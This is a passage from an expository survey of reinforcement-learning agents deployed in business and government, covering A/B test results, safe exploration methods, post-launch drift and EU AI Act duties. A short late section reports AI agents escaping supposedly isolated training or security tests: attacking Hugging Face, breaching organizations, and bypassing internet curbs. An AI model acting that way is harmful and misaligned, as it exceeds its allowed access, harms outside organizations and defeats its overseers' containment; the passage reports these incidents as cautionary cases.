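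The new agent combined IQL, which learns values from logged actions, with a model of how users respond. The model predicted whether a user would accept an offer and finish the advertisement, and how much revenue would result. Its errors grew quickly when it predicted several offers ahead, so the agent trained on only one simulated offer at a time. Without pessimism, here a penalty on the value of simulated actions, the agent's estimated profit gain fell from 20.8% to 3.5%.

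The reward is ad revenue minus a fixed multiple of the bonuses paid. The developers chose a multiple that kept estimated spending close to its past level, and separate software enforces the overall budget. The company also required that a new policy not reduce users' continued use of the app.

It then ran four A/B tests in succession, each with more than 10 million devices per group. The differences in bonus spending were not statistically significant in any of them. The last column shows the scoring model's estimate from past data:

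| Old policy | New policy | Change in net profit per user | Offline estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model | TD3+BC | +7.72% | +9.0% |
| TD3+BC | Plain IQL | −0.92%, not significant | −2.4% |
| TD3+BC | Model-based IQL | +7.96% | +8.2% |
| Model-based IQL | Plain IQL | −6.56% | −8.6% |

The last test is unusual and valuable because the company had already adopted the better policy and tested what would happen if it removed the user model. The third and fourth results imply that plain IQL earns about 0.9% more than TD3+BC. In the direct comparison, it earned 0.9% less, a small difference given the uncertainty. The p-values for the three clear results were below 0.0001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

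Like fitted Q evaluation, the scoring model predicted all four directions correctly, but one of the live results was indistinguishable from zero, so there were only three directions to predict. The developers calculated the estimates for policies they had already tested live, and had to reconstruct one policy because its original file was missing. They also warn that the scoring model and the agent's user model may make similar errors, because both learn from much the same information.

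Retraining plain IQL on newer data with the same settings led it to show people about a quarter more advertisements, a change that profit alone would have hidden because both versions earned similar profits relative to TD3+BC. In the second test, the original version led to 1.2% fewer ad views than TD3+BC. In the fourth, the retrained version led to 23.7% more than model-based IQL, which had produced about as many as TD3+BC. Total spending stayed about the same in the fourth test, so the average bonus per ad view fell by about 19%. The company did not detect any effect on continued use over 7 or 30 days, although users might react to such a change more slowly.

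### Login prompts at Facebook

When someone enters the wrong password, Facebook can send a one-time code or ask the person to try again. A code helps people who have forgotten their password, but the company pays to send it. *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Apostolopoulos, 2021) describes an agent that makes this choice.

Facebook chose between the two prompts by coin toss for three weeks. Every logged decision therefore had a known propensity of 0.5, and no hidden factor could have influenced it. The developers trained a neural network to estimate Q-values from this log and used doubly robust estimates to compare candidate policies. The reward used fixed weights to combine whether the user was active that day with the cost of codes, and neither had a separate limit.

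A month-long live test compared the agent with an earlier machine learning model and two fixed rules:

| Policy | Monthly user engagement | Cost of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask again | Baseline | Baseline |
| Always send a code | +2.81% | +120% |
| Earlier model | +2.58% | +81% |
| Reinforcement learning agent | +2.55% | +70% |

The agent kept engagement about the same as under the earlier model while reducing the total cost of codes by about 6%. It also halved the number of people who turned off password-reset notifications.

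The agent sent a code after 23% of failed logins, compared with 56% for the earlier model. Surprisingly, this didn't save more money. Perhaps people who failed a second time generated more prompts, or requested a code themselves.

This is good evidence that the new system was better, but weaker evidence that planning ahead was the reason. About 80% of the sequences had only one step, so most decisions were close to a contextual bandit problem. The agent also learned differently from the earlier model, and the test compared the complete systems.

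Apostolopoulos also found that deciding by coin toss reduced monthly engagement by 0.69% and raised the cost of codes by 3.8% compared with the trained agent. A company can reasonably accept this for three weeks of useful data, but random levies would be much harder to justify.

### Tuning an existing bidding rule

Meta, Facebook's parent company, also runs software that bids for advertising space on behalf of advertisers. It is designed to get as much value as possible from each campaign without exceeding the budget. Advertisers want to understand how the software spends their money, so the developers kept the existing bidding rule and used reinforcement learning only to tune it.

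Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, illustrate the method with the proportional and integral parts of a PID controller, although Meta's own rule is different:

$$\text{new bid}=\text{last bid}+K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I$$

Here Δ is how far spending is behind schedule, and *I* is the running total of these gaps. Suppose the last bid was $1.00, spending is 10 percentage points behind and *I* is 0.2. With *K*<sub>P</sub> at 0.5 and *K*<sub>I</sub> at 0.1, the next bid is 1.00 + 0.05 + 0.02, or $1.07. If training reduces *K*<sub>P</sub> to 0.3, the bid is $1.05. Training changes only the two constants, so an engineer can still see that the software bids more when spending falls behind.

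To collect data, Meta ran the old rule with small random changes to its bids. The developers then used CQL to train a neural network to estimate the value of bids, and used its estimates to adjust the rule's constants. The network could use information that the rule doesn't have, because it was used only in training. Afterwards, the developers discarded the network and deployed the rule with its new constants. They report statistically significant gains over the original constants in a series of large A/B tests, even though Meta had already tuned the rule carefully.

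Keeping the rule makes its behaviour easier to check, but some settings can still be unsafe. If *K*<sub>P</sub> is too high, for example, bids can swing up and down. The agent can also adjust only the rule's constants, so it cannot learn to respond to information the rule does not use.

### Before-and-after comparisons and A/B tests

A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier period to forecast what would have happened without the new policy. An error in that forecast affects every case, so adding cases does not reduce it. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the system, New York's collections grow by an average of 3% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on the system's effect would then be about 4 points, whether the state had 10,000 debtors or a million.

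In an A/B test, a recession or a holiday affects both groups, so its effect mostly cancels out. Facebook could therefore measure effects on monthly engagement with a margin of error of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker when more things besides the agent can change. In a coal plant, little else changes within an hour, although the readings fluctuate. A data centre can measure server load and compare periods when the load was similar. A tax department's comparison spans a whole year, during which the economy, its staff and its debtors also change.

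Engineers who can't split a machine into two groups can compare the old and new policies by switching between them on randomly chosen days. This works only if the effects of one day fade before the next, so it would not work for levies, which can affect a debtor for years.

A/B tests can also mislead when the two groups affect each other. If campaigns with new bidding constants compete with campaigns that use the old ones, some of their gain may come at the other group's expense and would disappear once everyone used the new constants. A month-long test can also miss slow or rare harm, however many people take part.

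### Failures and missing results

None of the six accounts is about a system that was withdrawn because it caused harm, though some include smaller failures. ByteDance decided not to adopt plain IQL after its inconclusive test. On the small data-centre test system, CQL and an earlier cooling method used less energy but let temperatures exceed the limit. The researchers had tested these methods there because a breach would have been unacceptable in a commercial data centre.

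Other results are missing. DeepThermal's developers published live results for only one of the four plants. New York's paper covers one year of operation, and the $120–150 million in benefits it gives for three years is a forecast. It is unclear what happened to the AI Clinician's planned bedside study.

Organisations probably publish their successes more readily than their failures. All six accounts have authors who worked for an organisation that built or used the system. Four of the data-centre researchers worked for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the project and supported the tests. The New York paper appeared as part of the Franz Edelman Award for achievement in operations research, which is likely to feature successful projects. By contrast, more than half of the earlier A/B tests at Adyen, a payments company, were inconclusive.

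Selective publication can exaggerate gains as well as hide failures. If 100 companies each tested a policy that raises profit by 1%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, about 17 would find a statistically significant gain. If only those 17 published, the average reported gain would be about 2.5%. Very clear results, such as ByteDance's, are much less vulnerable to this exaggeration, but they still don't show how many other companies tried the same method and gave up.

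### Is learning confined to one component?

Rawat concludes from field deployments that companies usually confine learning to one component of a larger system. The six systems described here broadly support this:

| System | What the learned policy chose | What remained outside it |
|---|---|---|
| New York tax collection | The next action for each group of debtors | Legal rules, staff budgets and complex cases |
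| DeepThermal | Recommended settings for the plant's main controls | The operators who carried out the recommendations in the live tests |
| Data-centre cooling | Fan speeds and valve openings | The chilled water supply and the server loads |
| ByteDance incentives | The size of each bonus | Budget ceilings and the sale of advertisements |
| Facebook login | A code or another attempt | The rest of the login process |
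| Meta bidding | The constants in a bidding rule | The form of the rule |

Almost any system is a component of something larger, so calling both DeepThermal and the bidding agent components hides a large difference in how much their learned policies can affect. DeepThermal's recommendations cover most of the combustion process, whereas the bidding agent changes only the constants in one rule.

The number of decisions an agent controls is also a poor guide to the damage it could do. Facebook's agent could choose the wrong prompt for many users, but each mistake would waste the price of a code or lead to another failed login. The cooling agent controlled only part of a data centre, but it sent commands straight to the equipment that keeps the servers from overheating. The operator limited the risk at first by giving the agent only some of the units, but this protection ended when the agent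 took over all of them. In New York, about 300 rules determined which actions were permitted, but a levy that followed every rule could still take money that a debtor needed for rent.

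## How can an agent keep learning safely after launch?

Most of the agents in the previous section learned from a log and then followed a fixed policy until engineers retrained them. Such a policy can become outdated, and the log may contain no evidence about the best action. An agent that keeps learning can correct both problems, but it has to try unproven actions on live cases.

Better simulators do not always remove the need to learn from live data. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) compared ten bidding policies for Alibaba's advertising system in a simulator and in live A/B tests. The policy that ranked first in the simulator came ninth in the live tests, with a loss of 2.5%. The best policy in the live tests gained 4.4% but had ranked seventh in the simulator. The simulator covered one of the auction's two stages and kept market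 prices fixed, although real prices depend on what other advertisers bid.

### Exploring with a reserve

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies how a company can try new actions while keeping its total earnings close to what its existing policy would have earned. Suppose the existing policy earns $100 a case and total earnings can fall at most 5% below that baseline. After 1,000 cases, the company must have earned at least $95,000, so it can run at most 50 trials that earn nothing.

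It can't run those trials at the start, because the limit applies after every case. The agent first has to build up a reserve, which after *t* cases is

$$Z_t=\text{total earnings}-(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

Here μ<sub>0</sub> is the $100 the baseline earns per case, and α is 5%. Each baseline case adds $5 to the reserve and a trial that earns nothing uses $95, so the first such trial can't come before case 20. A trial that earns $60 uses $35, and the limit would allow 125 such trials in 1,000 cases.

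The agent doesn't know in advance what a trial will earn. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, deals with this in four steps:

1. For each new action, it calculates a range that probably contains the action's average earnings.
2. It picks the action with the highest upper end.
3. It works out what the reserve would be if every new action, including those already taken, earned only the lower end of its range.
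4. It takes the action if that reserve is not negative. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

An untried action has a lower end of zero, so the agent counts the first trials of that action as earning nothing. If it is confident after 40 trials that the action earns at least $110, it recounts each of those trials as adding $15 to the reserve. The agent can then use the action without limit.

A simpler method builds the whole reserve before it tries any new action. If learning could cost up to $10,000 compared with the baseline, this takes 2,000 baseline cases. If a new action turns out to earn $120 per case, $20 more than the baseline, the delay will have cost $40,000. Wu and colleagues prove a much better guarantee for Conservative UCB, and also prove that in the worst case any algorithm loses some reward because of the limit.

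Their main guarantee covers expected earnings, so actual earnings can still fall short through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies its guarantee to the money actually earned, but assumes that the baseline pays a constant amount, whereas the amounts collected from real debtors vary. With a standard deviation of $100 per case, even a department that tried nothing new would have about a 6% chance of ending 1,000 cases below $95,000.

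*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to cases that differ from one another and uses a company's existing strategy as the baseline. Long sequences are harder because, according to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), going back to the baseline may not refill the reserve immediately. For example, customers who have just received several large discounts may buy less at the old price than they used to.

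A department could keep a second reserve for complaints, since a reserve of money doesn't limit other harms. Calls have a 1% complaint rate, so under the 3% limit each call adds 0.02 complaints to the reserve. If the agent knows nothing about levies, it has to assume that the first one will cause a complaint, which would use 0.97 of the reserve, so it must make 49 calls first. Once it knows that the true rate is 9%, a levy uses only 0.06 and the agent can impose one for every three calls, which is the 25% share that was best under this limit.

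When an action is a number, such as a bid, the agent can explore by making small changes to the deployed policy's actions. Mou and colleagues prove that if the value of a campaign changes smoothly with each bid, small changes to the bids can cause only a limited loss. Suppose raising or lowering one bid by a cent changes the campaign's value by at most $2. An agent that explores for ten bids and may lose at most $100 can then change each bid by up to 5 cents. The guarantee fails if a one-cent change can alter the value by more than $2. *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding* (2024) proves that the agent's expected return over a whole campaign is at least a chosen share of a known safe policy's, whatever exploration policy the agent uses.

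### Keeping every intermediate policy within the limit

A learning agent runs many policies before it chooses one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes algorithms that may return a policy with small constraint violations from those that must return one with none. Even the stricter requirement applies only to the returned policy, so the agent could violate the constraint many times while learning.

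Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that with high probability their method keeps every intermediate policy within the limit. It adds a logarithm of the unused allowance to the return:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)+\eta\,\ln\left(d-J_c(\pi)\right)$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches *d*, so it acts as a barrier. The constant η sets how far from the limit the agent stays. In the collections example, with complaints in percentage points, the best policies are:

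| η | Share of levies | Complaints | Collected per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 | 12.5% | 2.0% | $107.50 |
| $1.50 | 22.5% | 2.8% | $113.50 |
| $0.15 | 24.75% | 2.98% | $114.85 |

The barrier acts as a penalty on complaints equal to η divided by the unused allowance. With η at $1.50, the penalty is $0.75 per percentage point when the complaint rate is 1% and $15 when it is 2.9%. The penalty therefore rises before a violation, unlike an ordinary multiplier, which rises after one.

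A large update could still jump over the barrier. To prevent this, the agent estimates the unused allowance and how quickly it is shrinking, then limits the size of its next step. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent starts from a known policy that is strictly within the limit, such as calling everyone.
- Whenever the policy is near one or more limits, some small change would move it away from all of them. Limits that conflict make this harder. If the department also had to collect at least $114 per case, fewer levies would reduce complaints but bring it closer to that minimum.
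- The policy remains random enough to keep exploring, and the chosen type of policy can come close to the best one.

The guarantee takes more data. Ni and Kamgarpour show that halving the final error takes roughly 64 times as many samples, compared with 16 times for a leading method that meets the limit only on average over training. Working near the limit also takes more data, because the bound on the samples needed for each update grows 16-fold when the unused allowance halves. For one limit and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the total number of samples contains a factor of 10<sup>22</sup>, so a department couldn't use it to plan a trial.

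In their experiment, which used only a small grid world, the method stayed within the limit, but so did two others after the researchers had tuned their step sizes by hand. The new method needed no such tuning, which is an advantage because hand-tuning on live cases would mean breaking the limit to find out where it is. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the barrier to agents that learn from people's judgements. Its guarantee also covers the slightly altered policies that the agent runs to find out which way to change its policy.

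### Falling back on a cautious policy

A known safe policy can also take over when a trial becomes too risky. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), takes such a policy from offline data or a simulator. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to the highest plausible cost of taking that action and following the safe policy from then on. If the total reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over immediately.

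Suppose a server room is allowed to be above 27°C for at most 30 minutes a day. By noon it has been above that temperature for 12 minutes. Trying a new fan setting might add 5 minutes, and the old controller might add up to 8 more during the rest of the day. The total could reach 25 minutes, so the agent can try the setting. By two o'clock the room has used 20 minutes, and another trial could bring the total to 32, so the old controller takes over.

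The agent plans its trials in a learned simulator, where a run ends whenever the cautious policy would have to step in. The agent then receives only a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would collect, which gives it a reason to find safe ways of doing better. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method stays within the safety limit in every episode, and they report good results in simulations and on real hardware.

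The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every plausible model of the system, and that the real system is among those models. A policy learned from last year's records may not be safe this year. The designers also need to know how abruptly the system can change. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a similar switch for robots that handle objects, with a separate recovery policy taking over whenever the predicted risk is too high. Both methods resemble a run-time filter, except that the agent keeps learning while the filter is on.

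### The drop when live learning starts

An agent that performs well after offline training can get worse as soon as it starts learning from live cases. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents trained with IQL and CQL fell to a success rate of nearly 0% on a simulated kitchen task when they continued training without the offline data, and never recovered. A third agent, whose offline training was designed for later live learning, recovered but did not improve much beyond its starting level.

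Pessimism is part of the cause. Suppose a first call brings in $100 and leads to an unfamiliar state worth $80, but pessimistic training has lowered the estimate for that state to $20. When the agent learns from the first live records, its target for the call is 100 + 0.9 × 20, or $118. It switches to a levy worth $160, even though the call is worth 100 + 0.9 × 80, or $172. Each update can spread the low estimate to earlier decisions. Zhou and colleagues found that errors on the new data stayed small while errors on the old data grew, so an engineer watching only the new data would miss the problem.

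Keeping the old log in training prevented the collapse but slowed later learning. One alternative is to run the offline policy unchanged for 5,000 steps before updating it, which would take about half a month in the department. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that imitate the behaviour in their data as they learn. Once the old log is gone, such an agent copies its own recent actions, which erases what it knew and narrows the range of actions it tries. Freezing the earlier model of behaviour worked much better.

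In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping the agent close to either the offline policy or the old data, whichever has the higher average return. This rule correctly predicted the outcome in 45 of 63 simulated settings and predicted the opposite in only three. They also measure the worst drop during learning, which doesn't show up in the final result. If a policy collects $115 at launch, falls to $92 and ends at $125, the final gain is $10 but the worst drop is $23.

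The drop in performance can last a long time. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured it in 24 simulated runs of a new method. The median run took 12,000 steps to return to its starting level, and the slowest took 38,000. For an agent making 10,000 decisions a month, that would be about five weeks and almost four months. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying large updates.

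It also found that the right amount of pessimism depends on whether conditions have changed. When the live task matched the log, cautious policies reached an average score of 86 after further learning, and optimistic ones reached 57. When the researchers changed the task, cautious policies reached 34 and optimistic ones 68. An organisation therefore can't assume that the safest policy at launch will also adapt best.

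### How conditions change after launch

**Customers and markets change.** In a recession, a levy that used to bring in $160 might bring in $90. The department can keep a random 5% of debtors on the baseline policy to find out why results are falling. If results fall in both groups, conditions have probably changed. If they fall only in the agent's group, the policy is the more likely cause.

An alarm can detect large changes quickly, but small ones take longer. Suppose the agent handles 2,500 cases a week with a 3% complaint rate, and the alarm goes off when the weekly rate exceeds 4%. It would go off by chance about once in nine years. If the true rate rose to 5%, the alarm would almost certainly go off within a week, but at 3.5% it would take 12 weeks on average. A second alarm that adds up small excesses from week to week would catch the smaller rise sooner. Complaints may arrive months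 after a decision, so the department should monitor the share of levies as well.

**People adapt to the policy.** Suppose the agent forgives 40% of the debt of anyone who misses three payments. This brings in an extra $50 from each of 500 debtors who would otherwise have paid little, or $25,000 in total. But if 300 people who would have paid their $1,000 debts in full now miss payments to get the discount, the department loses $400 on each of them, or $120,000 in total. An A/B test that enrolls people only after their third missed payment can't detect this loss. Releasing the policy in a few districts first would help if the department counts how many people there start missing payments.

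Retraining an agent on its own decisions narrows the data's coverage of actions it rarely takes. If clerks levied 10% of 10,000 debtors a month and the agent levies 1%, the new log contains 100 levies a month instead of 1,000, and the standard error of their average value is about three times larger. If the agent stops using levies, it can't learn whether they have become more useful. Permanently randomising a small share of decisions keeps this evidence coming in, as long as the system records the probability with which it chose each action.

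**Cases affect one another.** Suppose a shop has 100 items and 200 customers, of whom half would buy at the normal price and 80% at a discount. An A/B test offers the discount to half the customers, so 80 people in the discount group and 50 in the other group want an item. If they all have the same chance of getting one, the discount group buys about 62 and the other group about 38. The discount seems to raise sales by 60%, but the shop would have sold all 100 items at the normal price.

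A switchback test avoids this by switching the whole shop between policies on random days. If the shop restocks every night, it sells 100 items under either policy and the apparent gain disappears. But each day counts as only one observation, however many customers come in. If daily sales vary by 10%, a 28-day test would have a margin of error of 7 to 8 percentage points.

### Staged release

An organisation can start with a silent trial, in which the agent proposes actions but the existing policy makes the decisions. This reveals missing data, forbidden proposals and unexpectedly frequent levies without affecting anyone. The trial can't show what would happen if the agent acted, so the next step is to let the agent decide a small share of live cases.

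How large that share needs to be depends on how rare the harm is. For a department with 10,000 cases a month and a harm that affects one case in 1,000:

| Stage | Cases decided by the agent each month | Chance that the harm occurs at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 0 | 0% |
| 1% of cases | 100 | 10% |
| 10% of cases | 1,000 | 63% |
| All cases | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

One month at 1% without an observed harm is therefore weak evidence of safety. The agent must decide about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of such a harm appearing at least once.

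If the agent changes its policy after every case, the policy that passed one stage is no longer the one in use at the next. Updating in batches avoids this. Mou and colleagues alternate between collecting live data and training offline. An organisation could put each new version through a release test and the same stages before it replaces the current one.

The department should decide before launch which results will make it return to the baseline policy and who can order this. It also has to keep the baseline usable, because it may be unable to return if it has dismissed its clerks or stopped updating the old software. Returning will not undo levies already imposed, and debtors who have learned to wait for a discount may keep waiting.

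### Training and testing with real consequences

In 2026, several AI agents based on language models reached real systems while their developers were still training or testing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test that was supposed to be isolated. Anadolu Agency's July 2026 *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* describes similar breaches in tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Press Trust of India's September 2026 *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent contacted an outside chatbot. These agents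 could do far more than choose between a call and a levy, but the cases show that, unlike training on a fixed log, letting an agent act during training or testing is harmless only if the isolation works.

### Human oversight and records under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it. Article 12 requires automatic event records. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign competent people to oversee it and to keep the records under their control for at least six months, which may be too short for a lender that wants to learn from loans lasting several years. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.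 These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's July 2026 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law has moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
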